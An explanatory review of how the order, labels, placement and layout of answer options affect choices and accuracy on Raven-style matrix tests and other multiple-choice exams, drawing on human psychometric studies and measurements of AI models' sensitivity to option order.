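# How the position of answer options affects choices on Raven-style reasoning tests, in people and in AI systems

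## What is a Raven-style item, and what counts as a position effect?

Raven's Progressive Matrices are a family of non-verbal reasoning tests that the psychologist John C. Raven began developing in Britain in the 1930s. Each question shows a pattern with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from six or eight options. Psychologists use the tests to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems that depend little on schooling. AI researchers have been writing programs to solve them since the 1960s.

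A score on a Raven-style test should depend on how well the test-taker understood the pattern, not on whether the right answer is first or last, or whether the answers are below the pattern or beside it. A position effect is a change in choices or accuracy caused by how the answers are arranged, when their content stays the same.

### An invented item

Real test items lose their value once people can study them in advance, so Yang and Kunda (2023) drew new ones for their survey, *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*. The following item is also invented. Its problem is a matrix, a grid of nine cells with the bottom-right cell left blank.

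| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | white circle | white square | white triangle |
| Row 2 | grey circle | grey square | grey triangle |
| Row 3 | black circle | black square | (blank) |

The shape changes from circle to square to triangle across each row, and the shading darkens from white to grey to black down each column. The missing figure is therefore a black triangle, the same size as the other figures and pointing upwards like the two triangles above it.

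Eight figures appear below the matrix in two rows of four, numbered 1 to 4 in the upper row and 5 to 8 in the lower. Each figure is an option, and its number is its label. The correct option, here number 5, is called the key, and the other seven are distractors.

| Label | Option | How it relates to the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | white circle | copies a cell far from the blank |
| 2 | grey triangle | copies the cell above the blank |
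| 3 | small black triangle | the key at the wrong size |
| 4 | striped star | resembles nothing in the matrix |
| 5 | black triangle | the key |
| 6 | grey square | copies the cell diagonally above the blank |
| 7 | black triangle pointing down | the key upside down |
| 8 | black square | copies the cell to the left of the blank |

Test designers build distractors to catch particular mistakes. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* (Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four kinds derived from the error types in Raven's own manuals. A repetition distractor copies a cell next to the blank (numbers 2, 6 and 8), a wrong-principle distractor follows a rule other than the matrix's (1), an incomplete correlate is the correct answer with one feature changed (3 and 7), and a difference distractor is unlike any cell (4). A wrong answer therefore gives some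 evidence of how a person went wrong. A child who picks number 8 may just have copied the neighbouring cell, while a child who picks number 7 has probably found both rules but overlooked which way the triangle points.

### What the tests are for, and how the versions differ

Raven created his first matrices for a study of the genetic and environmental causes of intellectual disability. According to Yang and Kunda, the study needed a test that children and adults could take at home, at school or in a noisy workplace, whether or not they could read. Raven wanted it to measure what Charles Spearman, with whom he had studied, called eductive ability, the ability to make meaning out of confusion. Because the test measures whether people can work out the reason for an answer themselves, the tester shows them which option completes the first pattern but never explains why.

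The Standard Progressive Matrices, published in 1938, have sixty items in five sets, A to E. The items get harder within each set and from one set to the next. The Coloured and Advanced versions followed in 1947. The Coloured version keeps sets A and B and adds a new set, Ab, between them, for a total of 36 items. It also comes as boards with a part cut out and movable pieces instead of printed options. The Advanced version grew out of a harder test that Raven drafted in 1943 for British army officer selection boards. It has a short practice set of 12 items and a main set, which has had 36 items since 1962. *Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices*, a product page from the tests' publisher, Pearson, describes the Coloured test as the "easy" one, for children from 5 to 11, elderly people and people with impairments. The Coloured test spreads out scores in the bottom fifth of the population,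 and the Advanced test does the same for the top fifth.

In Raven's original tests, items that consist of a single picture or a 2 × 2 matrix have six options, and 3 × 3 items have eight. Someone who guesses at random therefore has a 1 in 6 (16.7 per cent) or 1 in 8 (12.5 per cent) chance of getting an item right. Over a whole test, a guesser averages 6 correct answers out of 36 on the Coloured version and 4.5 out of 36 on the main Advanced set. The Standard test has six options in sets A and B and eight in the rest, so a guesser averages 8.5 out of 60. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested AI models on Raven-style items that showed the matrix and all eight options in one image, and it also took 1 in 8 as chance.

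A person can score at chance without guessing randomly. Someone who marks the first option on every eight-option item will also get 1 in 8 right if the test has a balanced key, meaning that the correct option appears equally often in every position. If the correct option came first on 9 of 36 items, the same person would score 25 per cent.

### Order, label, placement and layout

"Position" can refer to at least four features of an item, and each can be changed separately in the invented item.

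Option order is the sequence in which the options appear. Suppose the black triangle and the white circle swap places but keep their numbers, so the order becomes 5, 2, 3, 4, 1, 6, 7, 8. The key now comes first but is still labeled 5, and the block of options stays the same shape and in the same place under the matrix.

If only the labels change, every figure stays in place and the printed numbers 1 and 5 swap. The black triangle is still fifth in the sequence, but a test-taker who wants it must now answer "1". Replacing the numbers 1 to 8 with the letters A to H is a milder label change.

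Placement is where the options are relative to the matrix. Moving the block of options from below the matrix to its right changes their distances from the blank, even if the order, labels and two rows of four stay the same. If the block is below the matrix and equally wide, the option nearest the blank is number 4, the striped star. If the block is to the right, with its bottom edge level with the matrix's, the nearest option is number 5, the key.

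Layout is how the options are arranged relative to one another. For example, the two rows of four can become a single row of eight, still below the matrix and in order from 1 to 8. This moves the black triangle from the left edge, directly beneath the white circle, to just right of the middle, between the star and the grey square. Writers of ordinary exams also treat layout and order separately. The University of New Mexico's *Rules for Multiple Choice Items* includes one rule about giving each option its own line and another about varying the position of the correct answer.

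Order and label are the easiest to confuse because shuffling usually moves the options' contents but leaves the labels in place, so an option moved to the front also becomes option A. In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of AI question answering based on research papers, the system chose D too often. D was also the last option, so a preference for the letter and a preference for the final place would have produced the same answers. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers put the correct answer in each of four positions in turn and found that some models avoided D, but they acknowledge that their method cannot separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the place.

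Other designs separate the order of the options from their labels. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let each option keep its identifier as it moved, so that only the order changed. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) replaced the letters with identical dashes and had the model write out its answer in full, so it had no labels to prefer. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) worked with questions about images. They controlled for order by rotating the options, then varied the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after each label, and the separator between options (a line break, a comma or a semicolon), and the models' accuracy still changed. Replacing line breaks with commas turns a column of options into running text, which is about as close as a written prompt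 comes to a change in layout.

The effects of removing the answer options or changing their content are not position effects. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models matrices written in text, both with eight options and with none. With none, the model had to produce the missing entry itself. Removing the options raised GPT-5's accuracy from 54.0 to 60.5 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 56.0 to 38.5. Replacing an easy distractor with a harder one is an example of changing the content.

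### Shifts in choices and shifts in accuracy

Suppose 100 people answer the invented item. Sixty choose the key, 25 the black square and 15 the upside-down triangle. The same people then see the options in another order, and this time 60 choose the key, 15 the black square and 25 the upside-down triangle. Accuracy is 60 per cent on both occasions. A psychologist who reads the errors, however, would conclude from the first result that most of those who failed were copying a neighbouring cell, and from the second that most of them had nearly solved the problem. (Whether a difference of this size is more than luck is a question for a statistical check such as a permutation test.)

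Many answers can also change with little effect on the total score. Song and colleagues reversed the options on 1,700 text questions, most of them at graduate level and the rest from law examinations. The model GPT-6.1-sol changed 170 of its answers: 56 went from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right, and 52 from one wrong option to another. Overall, it got six more questions right, a gain of about a third of a percentage point. Some of the 170 changes may not be due to the reordering, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. Song and colleagues ran repeats in the original order to allow for this.

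Reordering the answer options can change a test-taker's accuracy even if they keep choosing the same positions. Someone who always marks the first option has the same tally of chosen positions under every order, but gets a perfect score if the correct answer is always first and zero if it never is. Accuracy cannot change, however, unless some of the chosen figures do, because someone who picks the same figure for an item before and after reordering is right both times or wrong both times.

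*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) turns this reasoning into a bound. It defines the flip rate as the share of items on which the chosen content changes when the order changes. Items that do not flip add equally to accuracy under both orders, so accuracy can differ between the orders by at most the flip rate. GPT-6.1-sol chose different content on 170 of 1,700 questions, a flip rate of 10 per cent, so its accuracy could have differed by up to ten percentage points between the two orders.

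High accuracy also limits how many items can flip, but only loosely. If each item has K options and is shown in K rotations, each option appears in every position once. An item that flips must produce at least one wrong answer, so the flip rate cannot exceed K times the error rate. With eight options and 95 per cent accuracy, at most 40 per cent of items (8 × 0.05) can flip.

How much a given set of flips lowers accuracy depends on which option is the key. Ok and colleagues give an example in which four options, here called P, Q, R and S, appear in four rotations, and a solver picks P, then Q, then P, then Q. If P is the key, the solver is right under two of the orders and wrong under the other two. If R is the key, the same choices are all wrong, and accuracy would show no effect of order.

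*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) also reports that accuracy and flip rate don't always change together, again on text questions. Asking in two stages substantially reduced one model's flip rate without clearly changing its accuracy. A different prompting method raised another model's accuracy but left its flip rate about the same.

### The question Yang and Kunda raised

Yang and Kunda introduced this issue to the literature on AI and Raven's tests in a short passage on designing matrix items. They write that where the options sit relative to the matrix influences how often people choose each one, and that test developers should take this into account. They add that more research is needed on whether AI systems behave differently when the options are "located differently relative to the context and relative to each other", where "context" means the problem without its options.

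The question thus covers placement and also layout or order, since "relative to each other" fits both. It does not cover labels. An experiment that only shuffles a list of written answers addresses the second half of the question but not the first. Their claim about people concerns the distribution of choices, not whether scores rise or fall. They mention only "human experiment data" for it and cite no study, although Miller and Raven had published experiments on the subject in 1939.

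## Does the placement of options change what people choose on Raven's tests?

The earliest evidence that the placement of options affects choices on Raven's tests comes from Miller and Raven's 1939 experiments. *Error patterns on the Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices Test* (Kunda, Soulières and colleagues, 2016) describes them in an appendix reviewing some seventy years of research on wrong answers. This short, second-hand description gives the direction and rough strength of the effects, but no percentages or number of children tested.

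### What happened when Miller and Raven moved the options

A group of schoolgirls and a group of younger children, aged between five and a half and seven and a half, worked on versions of matrix problems that placed the options differently. When the options were in a horizontal line to the right of the matrix, the children strongly favoured those at the left end, closest to the matrix. When the options were in rows underneath, the children showed a weaker preference for certain positions. They tended to choose from the top row and, within a row, options a little to the right of the middle.

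These places are all near the blank, which is usually the bottom-right cell of the matrix. Nearness might also explain the difference in strength. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix might have six options the same size as its cells, with no gaps between them. If the options form a line to the right, level with the blank, the nearest is one cell-width from the blank and the farthest is six. If they form two rows of three centred under the matrix, the two nearest (numbers 2 and 3) are about 1.1 cell-widths away and the farthest (number 4) is 2.5. The options underneath differ much less in distance, so a preference for near ones would affect choices less.

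However, the comparison changes both the placement and the layout of the options, from a line on the right to rows underneath, so either could explain the weaker effect. Testing two rows on the right, or a single row underneath, would separate the two explanations, but Kunda and colleagues mention neither arrangement.

The children's choices also depended on which option was in the favoured position. On difficult problems they tended to pick repetition distractors, which copy a cell next to the blank, and this tendency interacted with their preference for near options. They chose the correct answer more often when it was in the favoured position than when it was elsewhere. They went on to examine more of the other options if the one in that position was obviously implausible, but tended to stick with a familiar wrong one, such as a repetition distractor.

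A designer could therefore make an item easier or harder without changing any figure in it. In the invented item, the striped star (number 4) is nearest the blank when the options are below the matrix. A child who looks there first will probably keep looking, because the star resembles nothing in the matrix. If the star swaps places with the black square (number 8), the child finds a copy of the figure just left of the blank and may stop there. The matrix is no harder to understand, but fewer children are likely to reach the black triangle. Yang and Kunda noted only that placement influences how often people choose each option, but Miller and Raven's evidence indicates that it can also influence their scores.

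### Copying a neighbour, or taking the nearest option?

Psychologists who study wrong answers on Raven's tests want to know what the test-taker was thinking, but a preference for nearby options makes that harder to infer. Kunda and colleagues use the manuals of the Coloured and Advanced tests to sort errors into the same four types as Epifania and colleagues. Those two manuals have different names for much the same errors, and the manual of the Standard test does not list error types.

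| Error type | What the chosen distractor looks like | Name in the Coloured manual | Name in the Advanced manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | a copy of the cell to the left of the blank, above it or diagonally above it | Repetition of the pattern | Repetitions |
| Difference | all white or all black, overloaded with elements, or unlike anything in the matrix | Difference | Over-determined choices / Confluence of ideas |
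| Wrong principle | a copy of a more distant cell, a cell turned or flipped, or an arbitrary combination of parts | Inadequate individuation | Arbitrary lines of reasoning / wrong principle |
| Incomplete correlate | the key with something wrong, such as its shading, size, orientation or number of parts | Incomplete correlate | Incomplete solutions / incomplete correlate |

Repetition, difference and wrong principle describe how the chosen figure relates to the matrix, while incomplete correlate describes how it relates to the correct answer, so a wrong option can belong to two types at once. In the invented item, the grey triangle is the same as the figure above the blank, but it also differs from the correct answer, the black triangle, only in shade. A child who chose it might have copied the figure without understanding the item, or might have worked out everything except the shade.

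Two coders classified the 372 distractors of the Standard test and found 130 that resembled the key closely enough to count as incomplete correlates but also fitted another error type. Kunda and colleagues decided these cases by rule. For instance, they counted any copy of a neighbouring cell as a repetition, because copying is simpler than half-solving the problem, and this rule settled 40 of the 130. The coders agreed on 82 per cent of their labels at first, and on at least 95 per cent after they had discussed their differences and sharpened the criteria. The scheme is workable, but what counts as a repetition error is partly a matter of convention.

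Children may also choose a distractor because of its position. Suppose 100 children see the invented item with the black square nearest the blank and the striped star directly below the square, and 30 choose the square while only 4 choose the star. The gap of 26 could come from the square's resemblance to the neighbouring cell, its position, or both. To separate these effects, the researcher has to swap the two figures and give the item to 100 similar children. If 18 now choose the square and 6 choose the star, being nearest the blank added 12 choices for the square but only 2 for the star. That would be the kind of interaction Miller and Raven described, in which a familiar figure gains more from a good position than an implausible one does. Without the swapped version, a researcher could attribute the whole gap to copying.

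The mix of distractor types can also make error rates misleading. According to Kunda and colleagues, every distractor on the second item of the Standard test is of the difference type, so every error on that item is a difference error, regardless of the test-taker's reasoning. Many earlier studies that reported high rates of repetition errors did not correct for the number of repetition distractors in the test. Some of the supposed copying in the older literature may therefore be due to the choice and position of distractors.

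### Choices counted on unchanged tests

In six other studies in the review, according to Kunda and colleagues, researchers left the answer options in their original positions and recorded which ones people chose. These counts can show that people choose some positions more often than others. But each position on a fixed test always holds the same figures, so the counts cannot show how much of the difference is due to position.

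In 1939, Raven published a paper based on 1,085 people in nine groups, from children of 3 to adult students and soldiers. The children under eight and a group of people with intellectual disabilities used boards and movable pieces, apparently a forerunner of the Coloured test, and everyone else took the Standard test. At every age and level of ability, people often chose distractors near the blank, especially repetitions or incomplete correlates. Raven also had the impression, though he did not measure it, that people answered faster when the distractors in the central position were "obviously wrong" and the key was towards the left. This fits the finding that people move on to other options when the one in a favoured place is implausible.

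Position numbers appear in the next study. Eysenck, in *A Study of Certain Qualitative Aspects of Problem Solving Behaviour* (1945), worked at a hospital laboratory for research on ageing. She compared 100 patients with senile dementia, whose average age was 73, with 2,790 healthy adults from an earlier study. The items came from sets A and B. Both groups chose positions 1, 2 and 6 more often than the rest, and the patients chose position 2 more often than the healthy adults did. Wherever an item offered repetition distractors, these made up more than three quarters of the errors in both groups. Copies of the figure above the blank misled more people than copies of the figure to its left. (Gonthier (2022), in a review of how culture affects people's handling of such figures, cites a report that some Aboriginal Australian groups also tended to pick the copy of the figure above.)

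Kunda and colleagues cite Eysenck, along with Miller and Raven, for the claim that many people choose options close to the blank. Eysenck's numbers support this less than one would expect. In the printed booklets, six options appear in two rows of three, with number 3 at the right-hand end of the upper row, close under the blank, and number 6 directly below it. A preference for near options should favour number 3 over number 6, but Eysenck's participants favoured number 6. They used a board version, which may have arranged the options differently. Tempting copies of neighbouring cells may also have happened to be at positions 1, 2 and 6, in which case the pattern has little to do with position.

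Bromley's 1953 study provides the least evidence on the effect of position. He asked 35 psychiatric patients, with an average age of 61, to explain their reasoning as they took the Standard test, and he judged that both the position of an option and its content influenced their choices. The summary does not list any favoured positions. Bromley saw the patients' mistakes as signs of a "primitive" way of thinking, but Weatherick found very similar errors among 236 healthy adults in 1966. Illness is therefore unlikely to explain the errors as a whole, although Weatherick's comparison did not cover position.

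Sigel (1963) studied boys aged 7 to 11. The younger boys made more repetition errors and more position-based errors than the older ones, and both kinds were most common when a repetition distractor was close to the matrix. The same combination held children's attention in Miller and Raven's experiments. However, Sigel compared different items, and items that differ in where the repetition distractor is placed also differ in many other ways, including difficulty.

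Forbes analysed answers from a far larger and more able sample, 2,256 people aged 15 to 30, to revise the Advanced test. In his 1964 paper, positions 1 and 4 were the most popular and positions 6 and 7 the least. He supposed that the way people scan the page favoured position 1, and that position 4 was closest to the blank. If the eight options are in two rows of four, position 4 is at the blank's end of the upper row. But position 5, at the far end of the lower row, is farther from the blank than 6 or 7 and was not among the least chosen, so distance from the blank cannot fully explain the pattern. Position numbers also refer to different places in different tests. Position 6, a favourite among Eysenck's participants, was at the end of a row of three, but in rows of four it is second in its row.

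Forbes examined how often people selected each position overall, which may include correct answers as well as errors. If so, the counts can be uneven even if nobody prefers any position. The main Advanced set has 36 items and eight answer positions, so the correct answers cannot be spread equally. At best, four positions hold the correct answer five times each and the other four hold it four times each. If people solve 60 per cent of the items and spread their errors evenly over the distractors, each position with five correct answers will be chosen about 13 per cent more often than each position with four. Counting only errors, and correcting for how often each position held a distractor, avoids this problem.

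Eye tracking on the Advanced test does not show whether the placement of options changes what people choose. In *Responses to Raven matrices*, de Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2023) use "centrality" to mean that 159 students looked more often at the middle cell of the matrix, not that they preferred certain options.

In the most recent of the six studies, Fajgelj, Bala and Katic (2010) analysed the answers of 2,334 Serbian children aged 4 to 11 on the Coloured test. The children, especially the younger ones, chose number 2 more often than any other option, possibly because it was closest to the blank. Whether it is closest depends on the printing. If the options are as large as the cells, numbers 2 and 3 are equally close, and if the block of options is only as wide as the matrix, number 3 is closer. The most popular wrong answers were copies of the cell above the blank or the cell to its left.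 The sample is large enough to rule out luck as the main explanation for these preferences, but Kunda and colleagues note that repetition and position often had overlapping effects in these data, so content and place are again hard to separate.

Both Sigel and Fajgelj's team found that position influences younger children more, and in the Fajgelj team's Serbian data the effect was not statistically significant among older children. The preference may well fade as children grow up, but part of the trend could come from how it was measured. Fajgelj and colleagues counted the items on which a single distractor attracted more than 20 per cent of the children. Once 85 per cent of an age group solves an item, no distractor can attract that many, even if every child who fails chooses the same one. A fairer comparison would look only at how wrong answers were distributed among the distractors at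 each age. Forbes's figures are another reason for caution, because his participants were adolescents and adults taking a test meant for able people, and their choices were still uneven.

The counts are somewhat uneven in all the samples, which differ widely in age, health and ability, so position probably influences choices in many kinds of people. The counts are much weaker evidence about which positions people prefer. Miller and Raven's result is better evidence on that question, despite the missing numbers, because the favoured place changed when the options were moved. People favoured the left end of the line when the options were on the right, and the top row and the middle-right when the options were underneath. A preference for a particular number, or for a figure that happened to be in one spot, would not easily produce that change.

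### Does a balanced test remove the preference?

Kunda and colleagues suggest that modern versions of the tests appear to have minimised the influence of position by spreading the key and the different types of distractor across the positions. They checked this on the Standard test by counting how often the key and each type of distractor appeared in each position. They classed the six-option items as 2 × 2 matrices and the eight-option items as 3 × 3 matrices.

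Kunda and colleagues checked whether the mix of distractor types varied with answer position. If most repetition distractors were in position 2, people who favored position 2 would make many repetition errors and look like habitual copiers. The counts were too small for an ordinary chi-square test, so the researchers compared the counts with simulated data. The mix did not differ significantly between positions (p = 0.99 for the 2 × 2 matrices and p = 0.96 for the 3 × 3 matrices).

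A p-value of 0.99 means that about 99 in 100 random tables with the same totals were at least as uneven as the real one. The options are spread more evenly than they usually would be by chance, which suggests that someone arranged them carefully. But some of the evenness is automatic, because every item has exactly one correct answer and on some items all the distractors are of one type.

This balance protects the study of errors. Suppose someone marks number 1 on all 36 of the eight-option items. Position 1 holds each type of distractor about as often as any other position does, so this person's errors will have roughly the same mix as a random guesser's, and nobody will mistake them for a copier. The balance also keeps their total score near chance. But an analysis of error types won't reveal their preference for position 1, and the balance gives them no reason to choose differently.

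Kunda and colleagues compared the errors of autistic and non-autistic people on the Standard test. They excluded one autistic participant because he had chosen option 1 on more than half of the 60 problems. One case is little evidence about people in general, but it shows that a person can strongly prefer one position even on a balanced test.

The Serbian results also suggest that position matters. The Coloured test shares sets A and B with the Standard test, and the check found the types evenly spread in these six-option items. Children taking the Coloured test still chose option 2 more than any other. The excess might come from the 12 items of set Ab, which the check did not cover, or from a few especially tempting figures in position 2. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that balancing has made position unimportant.

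In the rest of their analysis, Kunda and colleagues assume that spatial layout has negligible effects. The balance only partly supports this assumption, because they established it over whole groups of items and people make errors on only some of those items. The adults in their sample averaged 50.7 correct answers out of 60 in the non-autistic group and 48.5 in the autistic group, so a typical adult made about ten errors, presumably on the harder items. The types may be quite unevenly spread over those ten items even if they are evenly spread over all the items.

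Balancing also does not cancel the interaction that Miller and Raven found. Suppose that people who fail an eight-option item choose its one repetition distractor 20 per cent of the time when it is far from the blank, and 50 per cent of the time when it is in the nearest place. On a balanced test it is in the nearest place on one item in eight, which raises the average rate by nearly four percentage points, to just under 24 per cent. In the data of Kunda and colleagues, the errors of the two groups of children departed from random guessing by about two percentage points, and the largest departure among the adults was about seven. If two groups differed in how strongly they preferred near options, as Sigel's younger and older boys seem to have done, their error rates could differ by a few percentage points even if both groups were equally inclined to copy.

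## How large are position effects in other multiple-choice tests?

The surviving description of the 1939 experiments shows which way children's choices shifted when the options moved, but not by how much. School and university examinations can indicate how large position effects are, because thousands of people sit them and examiners often print versions that differ only in the order of the options. Most of their questions are verbal and list four or five options.

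### Separating position from content

In *Does the position of response options in multiple-choice tests matter?*, Hohensinn and Baghaei (2017) analysed the answers of 21,642 people who sat Iran's 2013 entrance exam for master's programmes in English studies. The exam had 60 four-option questions on grammar, vocabulary and reading. Candidates were randomly given one of four booklets, which contained the same questions but with the options in different places. If candidates with one booklet did better on a question than those with another, and the gap was too large to be luck, the order of the options must be responsible.

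They started from the Rasch model, in which a person's chance of solving an item depends only on the gap between the person's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, β:

P(correct) = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

Ability and difficulty share a scale, and its units are called logits. Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it, and someone one logit more able has a 73 per cent chance. The linear logistic test model, which Fischer published in 1973, then breaks the difficulty of item i into a sum of parts:

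βᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼηⱼ + c

Here ηⱼ is the difficulty that component j contributes, qᵢⱼ is the weight of that component in item i, and c is a constant that fixes the zero point. In this study the components were the questions and the four positions of the key, and a weight was 1 if the component applied and 0 if it did not. An item's difficulty was therefore one number for its content plus another for the position of its key.

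To estimate the two separately, Hohensinn and Baghaei treated a question with its correct answer in first place and the same question with it in third place as two different items. Six questions kept their correct answer in the same place in all four booklets, which allowed the researchers to put the booklets on a common scale. After removing questions with faulty data or poor model fit, they had 55 questions, which made 109 of these "virtual items".

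Compared with items whose key came first, items were 0.011 logits harder when the key came second, 0.057 when it came third and 0.067 when it came fourth. The table shows these differences converted, using the formula, into the chance of a correct answer for candidates who would have an 80, 50 or 30 per cent chance if the key came first.

| Position of the key | Added difficulty (logits) | Easy item | Medium item | Hard item |
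|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Second | 0.011 | 79.8% | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Third | 0.057 | 79.1% | 48.6% | 28.8% |
| Fourth | 0.067 | 78.9% | 48.3% | 28.6% |

The largest effect is a loss of 1.7 percentage points on a question of medium difficulty when the correct answer is fourth instead of first. A candidate with an even chance on all 60 questions would lose about one mark if every correct answer were last instead of first, and no real booklet is arranged that way. The sample is large enough to estimate the effect fairly precisely, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 2.3 points. For the second position, the interval includes zero. Hohensinn and Baghaei also fitted a model that ignored position, and it described the data almost as well.

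These are averages, and the model has only one number per position for the whole exam. If moving the key from first to last made one question eight points harder and another five points easier, the model would show only a small average loss. *Does Answer Option Positioning Lead to DIF in Reading Comprehension?*, a conference paper from April 2026, examined differential item functioning (DIF), which means that people of equal ability have unequal chances on an item because of the group they belong to. Among 10,000 people who answered 20 reading questions in four booklets, four questions showed large DIF, which an average over the whole test could easily hide. The booklet was a major contributor, especially in combination with gender, but the evidence linking DIF to option position is weaker because it comes from a reading of the questions afterwards.

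### Moving the most tempting wrong answer

Moving the correct answer also moves at least one distractor, and some distractors attract far more people than others. In *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items*, Lions, Dartnell and colleagues (2023) therefore controlled the positions of both, in two experiments within a Chilean national exam that 195,715 people took. A five-option item was slightly easier when the correct answer was at A than at E, and when the most frequently chosen distractor came after the correct answer and far from it. Lions and colleagues describe the effects as small but clear and systematic. An earlier paper from Chile, *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items* (2021), puts the effects of option position in general at under five per cent.

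In a smaller experiment with similar results, Shin and colleagues (2019) gave 496 undergraduates three forms of a test that differed only in the position of the most attractive wrong answer. *Los Efectos Posicionales en Ítems de Opción Múltiple* (Serrano-Blaya and García, 2024) reports that items were harder when this answer came before the correct one than when it came after, and that the difference was greater when the two were close together. Students who knew the subject well were less affected than weaker students.

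Serrano-Blaya and García's own data seem to contradict this. They collected 1,989 questions from 64 exams at a university in Madrid and found no relation between the position of the correct answer and difficulty. But the position of the most attractive distractor did matter in questions with four options. Students solved 68 per cent of those with this distractor first, but only 58 per cent of those with it last. This ten-point gap is much bigger than any in the Iranian exam and runs in the opposite direction to the Chilean result.

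However, nobody moved any options in Madrid, so the 68 and 58 per cent come from different questions, and those with the most attractive distractor last may be harder for other reasons. Position accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in difficulty (omega squared = 0.023). The results for the least popular distractor also look more like differences between questions than a habit of the students. Four-option questions were easiest when it came last, whereas five-option questions were hardest when it came last and easiest when it was in the middle. Serrano-Blaya and García also did not record whether the most attractive distractor came before or after the key, which is what mattered in the two experiments, so the experiments are the better guide on this point.

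### Is the key easier to find in the middle or at the start?

The best-known finding is that people favour middle positions. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess where*, report that when people write or answer an isolated question, they prefer middle positions to end ones by as much as three or four to one. The preference is far weaker in real tests. On a typical four-option test, about 55 per cent of wrong answers fall in the two middle positions, compared with 50 per cent if they were spread evenly. In data from large exams, questions with the correct answer in the middle were easier than those with it at either end, and they separated strong candidates from weak ones less well. Both effects were larger on hard questions.

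Their explanation is guessing, and a simple calculation shows how large its effect could be. If people who don't know the answer to a four-option question guess in the same 55 to 45 proportion in favour of the middle, each middle position attracts 27.5 per cent of them and each end position 22.5 per cent. Moving the correct answer from an end to the middle then raises a guesser's chance of getting it right by five percentage points. If 60 per cent of candidates know the answer and 40 per cent guess, the pass rate rises from 69 to 71 per cent. If only 20 per cent know it, the rate rises from 38 to 42 per cent. When more guessers get an item right, it also becomes less useful for identifying who knows the subject.

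Several later studies found an advantage for the first position instead. Hagenmüller (2020), in *On the Impact of the Response Options' Position on Item Difficulty*, applied Fischer's model to general-knowledge questions answered by 829 students aged 8 to 20. The questions were easier when the key came first than when it was in the middle or at the end. Holzknecht, McCray and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of response order on candidate viewing behaviour and item difficulty*, examined 200 four-option items from an English listening test, each with about 6,000 test-takers. They also found that the key's position affected difficulty, and they warn that candidates who happen to get many items with the key in last place might be significantly disadvantaged.

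The warning would hardly matter if position effects were as small as those in Iran. If a computer shuffled the options separately for each candidate on a 60-question test of medium difficulty, chance differences in where the correct answers fell would typically change a score by about 0.06 of a mark. Position effects may be larger in a listening test.

Cizek (1994) found no relation between the position of the correct answer and changes in a question's difficulty. As Hohensinn and Baghaei describe the study, 759 people took a medical certification exam in which 20 questions shared a single list of 30 options, and two booklets gave the list in different orders. Some questions became easier or harder, but the difficulties in the two booklets correlated at 0.99.

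Cizek's correlation of 0.99 rules out large effects of option order but is consistent with small ones in either direction. If the pass rates of the 20 questions had a standard deviation of 20 points, that correlation would still allow typical differences of about three points between the booklets. The sample was also too small to detect an effect the size of the Iranian one on any single question. With about 380 people per booklet, chance alone produces differences of three or four points on a question of medium difficulty. A researcher would need about 14,000 people per booklet to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1.7 points on one question.

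The rest of the disagreement is about the first position. If people avoid the ends, they should choose the correct answer less often when it comes first, and if they favour what comes first, they should choose it more often. A disadvantage for the last position fits Attali and Bar-Hillel's account as well as the later ones. The Chilean comparison was between A and E, both end positions, so it doesn't show whether the middle is better than either.

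In the Iranian data, the two middle positions and the two end positions added the same average difficulty, 0.034 logits. The easiest and hardest positions were both at the ends, so comparing only the middle and end averages would have hidden the effect of position.

Guessing alone can't easily account for this. About 97 per cent of the Iranian candidates answered every question, so those who didn't know an answer must usually have guessed, yet the middle gained nothing. Guessers in different places may have different habits. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, a study of veterinary exams, mentions that students are coached to pick C and avoid E when unsure. Such coaching would make a key at E harder to find than a key at A even if everyone read all the options with equal care. Habits can also form during a test. Serrano-Blaya and García cite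 a 1962 experiment in which Wevrick trained students to prefer the second of four positions by rewarding it part of the time. Items then became harder when the key was elsewhere. Carnegie (2017) found no such effect from a run of keys in the same position. Option labels also affect guessing. In *Reducing Position Effects in Guessing from Multiple-Choice Questions*, Palmer and Sauer (2017) weakened people's avoidance of the ends by replacing letters and numbers with dashes or shapes.

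Difficulty might explain why the two findings differ, if people favour the middle options when they guess on hard items but accept the first good answer they see on easy ones. The Iranian analysis can't test this, because it assumes that each position adds the same amount to every question. A model that let the effect of position vary with difficulty could test it, and the data from more than 20,000 candidates would probably be enough.

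The design of the studies may also explain the apparent preference for middle options. *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items* covers 8,800 questions from five years of Chilean university admission tests. The most attractive wrong option was most often at C and least often at E, while wrong options that fewer than 5 per cent of people chose were most often at E. Question-writers probably think of the most plausible wrong answers first and leave the options in roughly that order. People would then choose wrong answers in the middle positions more often even if nobody preferred the middle, so the figure of 55 per cent is weaker evidence of such a preference.

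It is less clear that this explains why questions with middle keys were easier, because the tempting distractor is in the question wherever the key goes. A middle key can't be as far from that distractor as a key at the opposite end. In the Chilean experiments distance made items easier, so if anything a middle key should have made a question slightly harder. The objection therefore weakens Attali and Bar-Hillel's finding about middle keys less than it weakens their count of wrong answers. Serrano-Blaya and García write that later research has not replicated the middle bias, but the Chilean paper on distractors lists a 2016 study by DeVore and colleagues that also found questions with middle keys easier.

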